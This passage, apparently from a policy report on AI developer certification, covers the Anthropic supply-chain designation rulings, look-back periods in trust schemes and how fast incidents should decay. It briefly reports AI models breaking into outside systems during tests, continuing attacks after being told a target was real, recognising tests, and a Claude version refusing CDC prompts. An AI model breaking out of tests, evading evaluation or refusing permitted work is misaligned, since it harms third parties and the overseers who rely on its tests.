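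Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government justified the designation in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to its models once the department had deployed them, and the government stopped defending the claim. An official repeated it in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one, a week later. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The D.C. Circuit had left Hesai's label in place, but Lin did not do the same for Anthropic's because the government's errors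 went beyond procedure.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It attributed the designation to the contract dispute rather than to Anthropic's public statements. It also accepted that the government had needed to act quickly and so could let the company respond after the designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

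The courts disagreed about retaliation and about whether Anthropic should have been heard first, but neither doubted the company's good intentions, which matters more for a safety record. The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

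On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

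A certifier could have kept one entry for the dispute and updated it as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Fair entry |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the exclusion | "Excluded after contract dispute; no safety finding published" |
| Early March | Two formal designations | "Designated under two laws; company disputes both" |
| Late March | California court blocks the first | "First designation blocked while the case continues" |
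| 8 April | D.C. Circuit declines to pause the second | "Second designation in force while the case continues" |
| 27 August | California court strikes down the first | "First designation struck down: law did not cover the conduct; court found retaliation" |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the second | "Second designation upheld; no finding of bad motive" |
| 13 October | Anthropic seeks a rehearing | "Rehearing requested; second designation still in force" |

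The entry should have added no points at any stage, because neither designation was based on an incident. The closest thing to an incident in Lin's order happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested malice or carelessness.

The claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model was different, because it would have raised a real safety concern if true. A certifier could have asked both sides for evidence in March and checked how the department installed and tested new versions. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Any remaining risk would therefore have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors.

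When the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, it decided that the department had the legal power to exclude the company, which is a separate question from whether the company manages safety well. The ruling therefore doesn't make the designation evidence of poor safety management. The designation still matters to defence contractors, who need to know whether they can use Claude, and the published entry would tell them.

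If the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, the certifier will need to read the court's reasons. A ruling that the law requires hostile intent would probably end the second designation, and if it does, the entry should say so. A ruling that the department should have heard from Anthropic first might only send the decision back to the department, and the designation could stay in place while the department reconsidered.

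## How far back do other trust schemes look, and from what date?

Even an entry upheld on every appeal eventually becomes too old to be of much use in judging the company. A certifier needs a rule for when to stop counting it, and other authorities have set very different time limits. The three years used in customs and the 24 months used in trucking, both described earlier, fall in the middle of the range.

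| Scheme | What counts | How far back | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public contracts | Convictions for serious crimes | Up to 5 years | Final conviction |
| EU public contracts | Other misconduct, such as joining a cartel | Up to 3 years | The "relevant event"; for a cartel, the competition authority's decision |
| UK public contracts, mandatory grounds | Convictions, some tax penalties, cartel decisions | 5 years | The conviction, decision or other event |
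| UK public contracts, discretionary grounds | Poor performance, professional misconduct and others | 5 years, or 3 for some grounds | When the buyer knew of the event, or should have known |
| US Justice Department, 2022 guidance | Earlier cases against the company | 10 years for criminal cases, 5 for civil and regulatory ones; less weight after that | The end of the earlier case |
| US "bad actor" rules | Certain convictions and fraud orders | 5 or 10 years | The conviction or order |
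| Paris Memorandum, ships | Faults and detentions | 36 months | The inspection |
| US Reactor Oversight Process | Significant inspection findings | Four quarters, or longer if not repaired | The quarter in which the finding enters the plant's assessment |

The Justice Department's guidance covers how much weight prosecutors should give a company's old cases when deciding how to treat a new one. The SEC's "bad actor" rules bar a company from a popular way of raising private money if it or certain people connected with it have a relevant conviction or order. A company's own conviction counts for five years and a director's for ten.

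The last two schemes most resemble trusted status because they decide how often inspectors visit. Under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement among maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, a low-risk ship may go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is inspected about every six months. The rating depends partly on the record of the operator's whole fleet, so one badly run ship can lead to more inspections of the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects every American reactor regularly and adds inspections when it makes a significant finding. The agency is revising this system, so the four-quarter period may change.

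### Why these lengths?

The UK Government's *Guidance on Exclusions* (2024) explains that suppliers are excluded to avoid risk, not to punish them. It treats an event more than five years old as no longer posing the relevant risk, and the Welsh Government's *Exclusions* (2026) repeats this. This is a reason to have a limit, but it does not explain why the limit is five years instead of four or seven. For the discretionary grounds, the guidance adds only that the new limit matches the one for mandatory grounds.

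The Justice Department had a similar reason. According to JD Supra, it considered old cases unlikely to reveal much about a company's current compliance culture. It gave the most weight to recent American criminal cases and to misconduct involving the same staff and managers.

The SEC largely inherited its periods. In 2010 Congress told it to write rules substantially similar to an older set, which already used five and ten years. Congress itself set the ten-year period for certain regulators' fraud orders. The article of the EU's procurement directive that sets limits of three and five years, as quoted by the Court of Justice of the EU in a later case, gives no reason for them. Those limits may change. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive, and the EU institutions aim to finish negotiating it by the end of 2027, according to National Law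 Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*.

The EU directive on port inspections does not explain its 36 months either, but inspectors may go up to three years without inspecting a low-risk ship, so a one-year record would often be empty. The NRC can use a shorter period because it has inspectors based at each plant. Keeping a finding open for a year also lets the agency see whether several problems overlap.

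None of these explanations includes evidence that the risk has faded by the end of the period, so a certifier that adopted the three years common in other schemes would be following a convention.

### When the rule and the guidance disagree

The look-back period in the UK's procurement rules is unclear. Schedule 7 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires buyers to ignore professional misconduct, and several other kinds of event, if they knew about it more than three years before their decision. The official guidance treats this three-year limit as a temporary rule for events that happened before the Act took effect, and applies a five-year limit to later events.

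Suppose a buyer learns of a supplier's misconduct in March 2026 and considers excluding the supplier in June 2030. The misconduct still counts under the guidance, but it stopped counting in March 2029 under the text of the Act. Guidance cannot override a statute, so a supplier excluded on the basis of the guidance would have a good argument in court.

The confusion may come from Schedule 6, which covers the mandatory grounds. Its three-year rule is temporary, because the three years end on the date the schedule took effect. In Schedule 7, the equivalent period ends on the date of the buyer's decision. An AI certifier could avoid this kind of dispute by printing the expiry date beside each new entry.

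### The Vossloh Laeis ruling

The leading European case on start dates concerned Vossloh Laeis, a German company that had belonged to a cartel of railway suppliers. After Germany's competition authority fined the company, Munich's municipal utility, which was suing it for losses the cartel had caused, excluded it from a new tender (Moccia, 2021, *Striking a balance between EU competition law and public procurement law*). EU law let the utility exclude a cartel member for up to three years from the "relevant event", so a German procurement tribunal asked the EU's Court of Justice what that event was.

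Vossloh argued that the period should run from the end of its participation in the cartel. The tribunal suggested the moment when the buyer became certain of that participation. In October 2018 the Court chose the date of the competition authority's decision, because this would make the period more certain and predictable.

In *Exclusion of Cartel Members from Public Tenders* (Informa Connect, 2018), the lawyer Julian von Lucius criticised the ruling. He noted that the directive counts from the judgment for criminal convictions but from an "event" for cartels, which suggests that the start dates should differ. He also objected that a slow investigation lengthens the exclusion however the company behaves. If a company left a cartel in 2020 and the authority decided the case in 2025, buyers could exclude it until 2028, after eight years of lawful conduct.

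The objection about delay is persuasive, but Vossloh's own proposal had a serious weakness, because a company whose cartel stayed hidden for three years after it ended would never have faced exclusion. The tribunal's proposal would have removed that advantage, but the same company could have had several expiry dates, since each buyer might have learned about the cartel on a different day.

The UK uses a rule close to the tribunal's proposal for its discretionary grounds. It also starts the period when a reasonably well-informed buyer would have known about the event, which limits the problem because a buyer cannot claim a later start date by ignoring widely public facts.

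### One AI incident, three start dates

Suppose a certifier looks back three years. An AI agent breaks into another company's systems in January 2026, the certifier and the public learn about it in January 2027, and a court rules against the developer in January 2029.

| Start date | When the period ends | Time on the record after discovery | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event, January 2026 | January 2029 | 2 years | Hiding incidents and delaying the ruling |
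| Discovery, January 2027 | January 2030 | 3 years | Reporting new incidents at once, but leaving old logs unsearched |
| The ruling, January 2029 | January 2032 | 5 years, or 3 if the incident counts only after the ruling | Settling early, or delaying the ruling, depending on when the incident begins to count |

Counting from the event is simple and treats every developer's incidents alike, but it means the break-in counts against this developer for a year less, because nobody knew about it for the first year. The ruling also arrives just as the incident expires, so a certifier that waited for the ruling would never count the incident. Nor could the certifier have counted the break-in if the developer had kept it secret until February 2029.

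Counting from discovery removes the advantage of hiding a break-in. A developer that reported the break-in within days would be clear of it by early 2029, a year before one that hid it until January 2027. But the count has to start when the certifier finds out. If the developer's security team noticed the break-in immediately and kept quiet, counting from the team's discovery would give the same result as counting from the event.

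Starting the period at discovery also gives a developer with years of unsearched logs a reason not to search them. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found an incident from January of that year in old test logs. If they had found one from 2022, a three-year period running from the event would already have ended, and reporting the incident would not have counted against the company. A period running from discovery would have kept it on the company's record until 2029.

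A certifier could handle this with two start dates. The period would run from the event if the developer found the incident itself and reported it promptly, and from the certifier's discovery in all other cases. In the example, a developer that found the break-in during a search in January 2027 and reported it that week would be clear in January 2029. If an outsider exposed it, the developer would be clear in January 2030. The certifier would need access to internal messages and search records to check that a developer had not known about an incident for years before claiming to have found it.

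### Rulings and delay

If the five years run from the ruling, the effect depends on whether the incident also counts while the case is open. If it doesn't, the developer gains a year with a clean record for every year it can prolong the case. If it does, the incident stays on the record for the length of the case plus five years. The developer would then be penalised for delays the court caused, and even with a good defence it might settle just to start the five-year period.

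Appeals make the difference larger. In July 2015 Spain's competition authority decided that Nissan's Spanish company and other carmakers had unlawfully exchanged information, but the decision became final only in June 2021, according to Loyens & Loeff. A three-year period would have ended in July 2018 if it ran from the authority's decision, or in June 2024 if it ran from the end of the appeals.

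In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice chose the later start date for a different purpose, the time limit for customers to sue the carmakers. EU Law Analysis (2025) regards this as a significant step in strengthening private claims. A later start gives victims more time to sue, but in a safety record it would keep the company under suspicion for longer. A certifier should check who benefits before copying a start date from one kind of rule to the other.

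The UK Act starts a new period for some rulings. A buyer can count a serious breach of contract against a supplier, or separately count a court's ruling that the breach happened. If the buyer learned of the breach in 2026 and a court ruled in 2029, the breach would stop counting in 2029 and the ruling in 2032, so the same failure would count against the supplier for six years.

An AI certifier that makes its own assessment can avoid most of these problems. It can let a later ruling change how heavily an incident counts without changing the incident's expiry date. A ruling that reveals something new and serious, such as proof that managers deliberately hid the incident, should be an exception. The certifier could then treat the concealment as a separate event with its own start date.

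Most schemes count back from the day of the decision, but the Justice Department measures the gap between the end of the earlier case and the conduct now under investigation, according to Mondaq. If a company settled a criminal case in 2015 and broke the law again in 2024, the gap is nine years, and the old case still counts in full even if prosecutors do not decide the new one until 2028. This means a company cannot make an earlier case expire by slowing down the investigation. A certifier could use the same method to decide whether a new incident is a repeat.

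### Incidents from before the scheme began

A new scheme also needs a rule for events that happened before it existed. For exclusion grounds that did not exist under the old law, the UK lets buyers consider only events after the new rules took effect. A trusted-developer scheme that opened in January 2028 and copied this rule would ignore all the 2026 break-ins.

The UK's reason is to avoid penalising suppliers for events they could not have known would count. That reason is weaker if exclusion is about risk and not punishment, as stated in the British guidance, because a break-in in 2026 is equally good evidence of a developer's security whether it happened before or after the scheme opened.

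Under an SEC rule that took effect in September 2013, earlier convictions and orders do not disqualify a company, but the company must disclose them to investors. An AI certifier could similarly publish incidents from before its scheme began and ask for proof that the problems were fixed, but count an incident towards the score only if the same thing happens again.

### Cut-offs, repairs and permanent records

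A fixed cut-off is predictable, and officials cannot extend it for a company they dislike. But a three-year cut-off treats an incident 35 months old very differently from one 37 months old, and it can hide a pattern. If a developer's agents break out of a test environment in January 2026 and again in March 2029, the first incident will no longer count when the second happens, so reviewers will never consider the two together.

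The Justice Department avoids this by giving old cases less weight instead of ignoring them. Jenner & Block's *Deputy Attorney General Announces Revisions to DOJ's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* quotes the 2022 memorandum's instruction that prosecutors should "generally" give such cases "less weight". Repeated misconduct can still matter outside the ten- and five-year periods, according to WilmerHale (2022). The firm also reports that between 10% and 20% of the department's corporate settlements and similar outcomes involve repeat offenders. Prosecutors can therefore still take patterns of misconduct into account, but a company can never be sure that an old case will no longer count against it.

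In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division adopted a firmer test for companies that report their own crimes. The division promises not to prosecute companies that meet its conditions, but a company can lose that promise if it had a criminal case over similar misconduct in the previous five years. Limiting the test to similar misconduct makes sense for AI too, because an old privacy violation is poor evidence that a developer cannot isolate its test environments.

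Another approach is to keep an event on the record until the company has fixed the cause. The NRC combines this with a minimum period. A significant finding normally counts for four quarters, but the NRC can hold it open longer if a follow-up inspection shows that the plant has not fixed the problem. The UK instead sets a maximum period of five years, after which a buyer must ignore the event even if the supplier has changed nothing. Fixing the problem can help the supplier sooner, because a buyer may exclude it only if the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur.

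The EU also lets a supplier return early if it compensates its victims, cooperates with investigators and changes how it works. Vossloh claimed to have done enough, but refused to give the Munich utility a copy of the competition authority's decision. The Court held that the utility could demand evidence strictly necessary to judge the company's reliability, even though the same evidence might help the utility's claim for damages. Moccia warns that companies may become less willing to confess to cartels if they expect to have to hand over such evidence.

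A developer would face the same choice if a certifier asked for its full incident file while victims were suing. The conflict should be milder than in Munich, because the certifier would not normally be one of the victims and could keep the file confidential unless a court ordered its release. The certifier would still need evidence, beyond the developer's word, that the problem had been fixed.

Some repairs are easy to confirm, such as cutting off a test environment's internet access, but repairs to a model's behaviour are harder because models can recognise tests. If incidents stayed on the record until testers were certain the fault was fixed, some would stay indefinitely. For behavioural faults, the certifier could accept a fixed period without a repeat, backed by outside searches of the logs, as reasonable evidence of repair.

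Permanent consequences are rare in these schemes. The clearest example is in European ports, where a ship with repeated detentions and a poorly performing flag state can be banned for at least three months, then 12, then 24. A further detention can make the ban permanent. The owner has had several chances by then, and the ban applies only to that ship, so the company can keep operating its others.

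A permanent bar from trusted status would affect a developer's whole business, though not its right to sell its products. It might be justified if executives knowingly hid an incident that killed people, since the certifier depends on honest reports. But a barred company has less reason to improve, and ten years later it may have different owners and managers. The certifier could instead keep the entry public permanently and let the company reapply after a long period if it can show what has changed.

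## What should set the length of a company's memory?

The three- and five-year periods used in other schemes are mostly conventions, so a certifier may prefer to work out its own. Here, a certifier's memory of a company means how long it uses an event in the company's record. The right length depends on how fast the company changes, how much the certifier learns about it each year, and how companies behave once they know when an incident will stop counting.

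### Too little data or stale data

Suppose an auditor estimates a developer's risk every quarter on a scale from 0 to 100. Each estimate misses the true risk by a random amount with variance s², because the auditor sees only part of the developer's work. The true risk drifts up or down at random, with variance d² per quarter. The certifier averages the last n estimates to judge the present risk.

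Averaging reduces the random misses to s²/n, which favours a long memory. But drift makes old estimates stale. A change in the latest quarter puts almost every estimate in the average out of date, while a change near the start of the period affects only the few estimates before it. Each change therefore shifts the average in proportion to the share of estimates that came before it. The squares of those shares average about one third, so n quarters of drift add roughly d²n/3:

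expected squared error ≈ s²/n + d²n/3

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives n² = 3s²/d², or

n ≈ 1.73 × s/d

If s is 6 points and d is 1, the ideal memory is about ten quarters, or two and a half years. If d is 2, it is about five quarters. Doubling the speed of drift halves the ideal memory. The table shows the squared error for both companies.

| Memory | Error from noise | Error from slow drift (d = 1) | Total, slow drift | Total, fast drift (d = 2) |
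|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| 15 months | 7.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| 2.5 years | 3.6 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 28.5 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 54.2 |

A memory twice as long as the ideal raises the squared error by only 25%, so the choice between two years and three matters little. But for the fast-changing company, a ten-year memory is about four times as inaccurate as the best one.

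Under the formula, a certifier with better data can also discard old records sooner. If the auditor examined four times as much of the company's work, s would roughly halve, and so would the ideal length of memory. Rare events need a longer memory, because a few years without one are weak evidence of safety.

In practice the certifier would have to guess d. It could look for drift by comparing how much estimates differ two years apart and one quarter apart. With the slow company's figures, the variance of the difference would be 80 over two years (2s² + 8d²) and 73 over one quarter (2s² + d²). A dozen developers would not supply enough data to tell those numbers apart reliably. Companies also change suddenly, for example when a new owner replaces the management, and after that even last year's estimates may be of little use.

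### A cut-off or a gradual decay

A certifier can give each incident a half-life, so that its weight shrinks gradually instead of dropping from full to zero on a cutoff date. With a half-life of one year, an incident worth 6 points counts for 3 after one year, 1.5 after two and 0.75 after three. The trucking scores described earlier also reduce an incident's weight as it ages, but in steps.

Decay makes better use of the data than a cut-off. In the drift model, the best half-life is about 0.69 × s/d, or roughly one year for the slow company, and its squared error is about 6.0, compared with 6.9 for the best cut-off. Decay also preserves some evidence of a pattern. In the earlier example of two break-outs 38 months apart, a three-year cut-off would never count both together, but with a one-year half-life the first still has 11% of its weight when the second happens.

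An incident's weight never reaches zero, so the certifier should say when it will stop counting the incident. If it drops incidents that fall below 5% of their original weight, one with a one-year half-life would stop counting after about four years and four months. Decay can also be too quick for serious incidents. In the invented scoring system, a concealed incident scored 18 points, and 12 points triggered a review. With a one-year half-life, the incident's score would fall below 12 in about seven months, perhaps before anyone had confirmed a repair. The certifier could wait until the repair is confirmed to start the decay.

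### What companies do when they know the expiry date

Companies react to the rules, which the drift model leaves out. Suppose trusted status is worth $2 million a year to a company, and skipping a safety check would save it $5 million once. Skipping the check would cause an incident that is certain to come to light, and the company would lose its status for as long as the certifier remembers the incident. A two-year memory would mean a loss of $4 million, so the company would still gain by skipping the check. Extending the memory to three years would raise the loss to $6 million, enough to make doing the check worthwhile. If only half of such incidents came to light, the memory would have to be longer than five years.

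A short memory can also produce a cycle. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a market in which newcomers see only the last few periods of a company's conduct. With a two-year memory, the company in the example could skip a check, behave well until the incident disappeared from its visible record, regain its status and then skip another check. Customers who can still see the incident know that the company is an opportunist, but they trust it more as time passes because it has a recovering reputation to protect. Liu and Skrzypacz call this growing trust a reputation bubble, and it harms later customers, who see a clean record.

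A permanent memory would end the cycle, but a company that had lost its status for good would have no status left to protect. In *Bankruptcy*, Elul and Gottardi (2015) study this problem in lending. Some borrowers in their model are safe and others risky, and lenders cannot tell them apart until one defaults. Risky borrowers can take care, which requires effort, but may still default. If lenders always remember a default, they shut the borrower out. If the record sometimes disappears, lenders again cannot tell the borrower from the safe ones, so the borrower pays a lower interest rate and has more reason to be careful. Forgetting also makes borrowers fear a first default less, so the best policy depends on how hard it is to take care. Lenders should never forget if care is so hard that risky borrowers never take it, but if it is easy, they should forget as often as they can without removing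 the reason to take it.

Elul and Gottardi also conclude that regulators have to impose forgetting. An AI certifier would be similarly tempted to keep using an old incident because it still seemed informative, so it should commit to expiry dates in advance.

The certifier also has to decide how to penalize a second incident at a company that has already lost its status. If a second incident only restarts the three-year exclusion, a company one year into it would lose just one more year by skipping another check. That would cost the company $2 million and save it $5 million. Adding three full years to the end of the existing exclusion would keep the cost at $6 million.

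*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) reaches a different conclusion about which records to keep. In its model, sellers switch between good and bad over time, and buyers learn a seller's quality only by buying. Say a product costs $1 to supply and is worth $1.50 if good and nothing if bad. If half the sellers are good, a product from an unknown seller is worth 75 cents on average, which is less than it costs to supply, so nobody buys it. With permanent records, trade eventually stops, because every good seller at some point turns bad, gets a bad review and never sells again, even after it recovers.

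Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose keeping bad reviews for a long time and deleting good ones quickly. The bad reviews keep poor sellers out of the group with no record, and deleting good reviews returns good sellers to it. If 80% of that group is good, an unknown seller's product is worth $1.20 on average and buyers will try it. As Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out, Elul and Gottardi favour the opposite, forgetting defaults and keeping successful repayments forever. Elul and Gottardi's model is mainly about encouraging effort, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's is mainly about finding out who has changed.

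A trust scheme that never discarded old incidents could lose most of its members in the same way. If each developer had a 20% chance of a disqualifying incident every year, only about 11% would still qualify after ten years. But a certifier can inspect a company that has lost its status, whereas the buyers in the model learn nothing about a seller they avoid, so the certifier has less need to forget bad records to find out who has improved. Deleting good results quickly still makes sense for AI, since a clean test of an AI model that the developer has replaced is weak evidence about its successor.

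### What happened when credit bureaus forgot

American credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's credit report after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, used the records of about 44,000 people who had been bankrupt and 20,000 with no bankruptcy on file. The removal hardly affected people with very poor credit scores. But people whose scores were just below the middle of the general population moved ahead of another 19% of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800.

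In a smaller monthly sample, the improvement disappeared within a year, and after 18 months scores were lower than predicted from the old scores, which had counted the bankruptcy. That sample included only 96 people whose bankruptcy was removed from their record, and the difference was no longer statistically clear after 24 months. In the larger sample, people whose bankruptcy was removed owed about $8,200 more than their earlier debts and scores predicted, and were more likely to be behind on a payment.

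Musto concludes that forgetting led lenders to give these people too much credit. The old bankruptcies may still have been good evidence of risk, or the additional borrowing may have caused the trouble. Both are possible with AI too, since a company's old safety record could still be evidence of risk, and lighter oversight could make the company less careful. The long-run comparison was with people who had no bankruptcy on file, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

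Sweden's experience was more encouraging. Its main credit bureau used to delete records of missed payments at the end of the year in which they turned three, so they stayed on file for three and a half years on average. From October 2003, it deleted them after exactly three years. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) compared people whose last missed payment was between January and August 2000, too early for the change to help them, with people whose last one was in the same months of 2001.

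A random sample, with groups of only 113 and 150 people, showed no reliable difference in later defaults. A larger sample of pawnshop customers, with groups of 2,035 and 2,584, did show one. People whose defaults were deleted sooner were about 15% more likely to miss another payment at any given time in the two years after deletion. Both groups faced the same three-year rule by then, so Bos and Nakamura suggest that people judged the next penalty by the one they had just been through. The longer wait may also have filtered out more of the people likely to default again.

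Lenders responded to the change by demanding better scores. Even so, new missed payments became slightly less common across the population, and households borrowed more, though other causes could explain both trends. Unlike in the American study, credit scores were still better two years after deletion than before it. Swedish records included parking tickets and forgotten bills, which may be weaker evidence about a person than a bankruptcy is. The results do not rule out that deleting records sooner was an improvement.

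Deleting bad records can also hurt people with clean ones. American credit bureaus removed court judgments and similar public records in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were removed, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a record, credit moved away from groups in which such records were common. Lenders could no longer tell who in those groups was a good risk. Chile made its bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people in 2012, and Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, show that in theory such a deletion can raise or lower total borrowing. If a certifier stops counting incidents too soon, it may likewise have to toughen its entry test for everyone, including developers that never had an incident.

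### How long past offenders remain riskier

In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) asked when an old arrest stops being useful to an employer. They looked for new arrests over 27 years among more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980. The longer a person went without a new arrest, the lower the risk of one. The table shows, for three offences, how many years it took for that risk to fall to the level of the general population of the same age.

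| First arrest | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The general population includes people who were arrested last month, so matching its risk is a fairly easy test. Past offenders remained slightly riskier than people who had never been arrested, even after 20 years, so an employer has to decide how much extra risk to accept. If it would accept a yearly chance of arrest up to five percentage points higher, people first arrested at 18 met that standard after 4.8 years if the arrest was for a property crime and after 8 years if it was for a violent one.

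The true periods are probably somewhat longer than these estimates, because the New York records omit arrests in other states. But the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011) describes a follow-up that broadly confirmed the estimates after adding people first arrested in 1985 and 1990, and records from Illinois and Florida.

A trust scheme is meant to identify better-than-average companies, so it should use the stricter comparison and remember incidents for longer. But a certifier that tolerated no additional risk might never forget an incident. The study also measured time without a new arrest, which is a more demanding test than time alone. Similarly, an AI certifier could gradually give an incident less weight only while the company has no similar incident and outsiders are checking its logs.

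### From people to companies

The time limits for young offenders' and borrowers' records should not carry over to AI developers. Young offenders tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, but companies don't mature on a similar schedule. A developer can replace the managers responsible for a failure within a month or keep them for 20 years. Borrowers may need good credit to rent a home or buy a car, so forgetting old defaults can spare them hardship. A developer without trusted status can still sell its products, so the case for forgetting its failures is weaker.

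Companies are also more likely than people to plan around an expiry date. Bos and Nakamura doubt that many Swedes noticed the announcement of the new rule, but a developer's lawyers would know the exact day an incident stopped counting. The economic models assume this kind of careful calculation, so they may describe companies better than they describe people.

In the credit studies, removing an old bankruptcy made the most difference to people whose records otherwise looked good, and this result probably does apply to AI developers. Most applicants for trusted status will look good on recent evidence, so old incidents may be especially useful for telling them apart. This is a reason for a regulator to give old incidents some weight for longer than it would if it were only looking for the worst companies.

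### Different periods for models and organisations

A single memory length would suit AI developers badly because some parts of a company change much faster than others. Models change quickly, and Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5 within months of the July incidents. Testers can also run a model hundreds of times in a week, which makes s small. Both favour a short memory. Habits of supervision and candour change slowly, and an auditor may be able to examine them closely only once a year, so judging them requires a long memory.

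One possible set of periods follows. The drift model supports their order, but the numbers are judgements.

| Cause of the incident | Example from 2026 | Half-life | Weight left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's behaviour | Mythos 5 kept attacking when told that its target was real | 6 months | 2% |
| Technical safeguards | A test environment had internet access by mistake | 1 year | 13% |
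| Management and supervision | Intrusions sat unnoticed in test logs for months | 2 years | 35% |
| Deliberate concealment | None established | No decay for 5 years | 100% |

Most incidents have several causes, so the certifier would have to divide the points among them. If it assigned 2 of an incident's 6 points to the model and 4 to management, about 1.4 points would remain after three years. If it assigned all 6 to the model, only 0.1 would remain, so companies would have a reason to blame their models. Anthropic's revised explanation of its July incidents was more worrying than the original, yet with these half-lives it would have made the points decay faster, because it attributed more of the blame to the models. The certifier should apply the longest plausible half-life until independent investigators have established the causes.

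A fault that recurs in new models should count as a management failure, since it probably comes from how the company trains or checks them. Four of Anthropic's models entered outside systems during tests. The certifier could reasonably ask whether these incidents shared a cause in training before giving them less weight as each model retires.

### Can a fast-moving company outrun its record?

A short memory could reward the companies that replace their models fastest. A developer that releases a new model every three months could retire the one involved in an incident and argue that the incident is no longer evidence about its products. Investigations may also be too slow for a short memory. Detailed analyses of the British institute's incident took about three months to appear. With a six-month half-life starting at the event, the incident would have lost about 30% of its weight before the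 certifier could read them.

Starting the decay after a confirmed repair would solve part of the problem. The certifier could also require a minimum amount of activity under outside checks, such as a million hours of agent operation, before a model's incident expires. Hours are harder to manipulate than a count of releases, because a developer could publish several trivial updates in a month. A large developer might complete a million hours in a few days, so the rule would also need a minimum waiting period.

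A certifier that uses a short memory can still be strict about approval. When a company changes quickly, its old record becomes less useful, but the certifier also knows less about what the company is like now. In the drift model, the smallest possible squared error is about 1.15 × s × d, so doubling the speed of drift doubles it. Even with the ideal memory for each company, the typical error in the example is 2.6 points for the slow one and 3.7 for the fast one.

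The certifier can build that uncertainty into its pass mark. If it wants an applicant's risk to be below 20, with a margin of two typical errors, the slow-changing company would need an estimated risk below about 14.7 and the fast-changing one below about 12.6. The fast-changing company would have to look safer on recent evidence because so little of its older evidence still applies. It could reduce the difference by letting auditors examine more of its work, which would lower s.

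## What should happen when status lapses or is lost, or when there is no record?

A company can lose trusted status without falling below any pass mark, for example by missing a renewal date, and a new company may have no record to judge. If a customer finds no current certificate for a developer in the certifier's public register, the developer may have sent in its renewal papers late, or it may have handed the certificate back a week after the certifier began asking about a break-out. The certifier may also have suspended or revoked the certificate. The customer should react differently in each case, but can't tell the cases apart if the register lists only current holders.

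This happens in practice. In a policy from BSI, a British certifier, a sentence promises that suspensions will appear in its public directory. An editor's comment, left in the text, suggests deleting the sentence because the directory shows only active certificates. A register could instead keep an entry for every company that has held the status:

| What happened | What the register could show | Effect on a new application |
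|---|---|---|
| Lapse | "Expired 31 March; no finding of fault" | None, beyond the usual renewal checks |
| Surrender during an inquiry | "Surrendered 4 May; inquiry continues" | The certifier finishes the inquiry first |
| Suspension | "Suspended 4 May", with the reason and end date | None needed if the company resolves the problem |
| Revocation | "Revoked 4 May", with the reasons and any appeal | A waiting period, then proof of change |

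Of the ways to lose status, surrender is the easiest to abuse. If the certifier drops its inquiry when a company surrenders its status, the company can avoid a finding and any bar on reapplying, such as the three-year bar in customs. The certifier should finish the inquiry and, if it would have revoked the status, impose the same waiting period as for revocation. Companies should agree to this when they first apply, because they will have little reason to cooperate after they leave. If a company still withholds evidence, the certifier can refuse any new application until the company provides it. Finishing the inquiry would also clear companies that left for innocent reasons, such as having stopped building advanced models.

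### The rules for AI management certificates

Companies can already get certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for an organisation's AI policies, risk assessments and controls. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the private bodies that issue management certificates of all kinds, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many clauses from these two certifier standards in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

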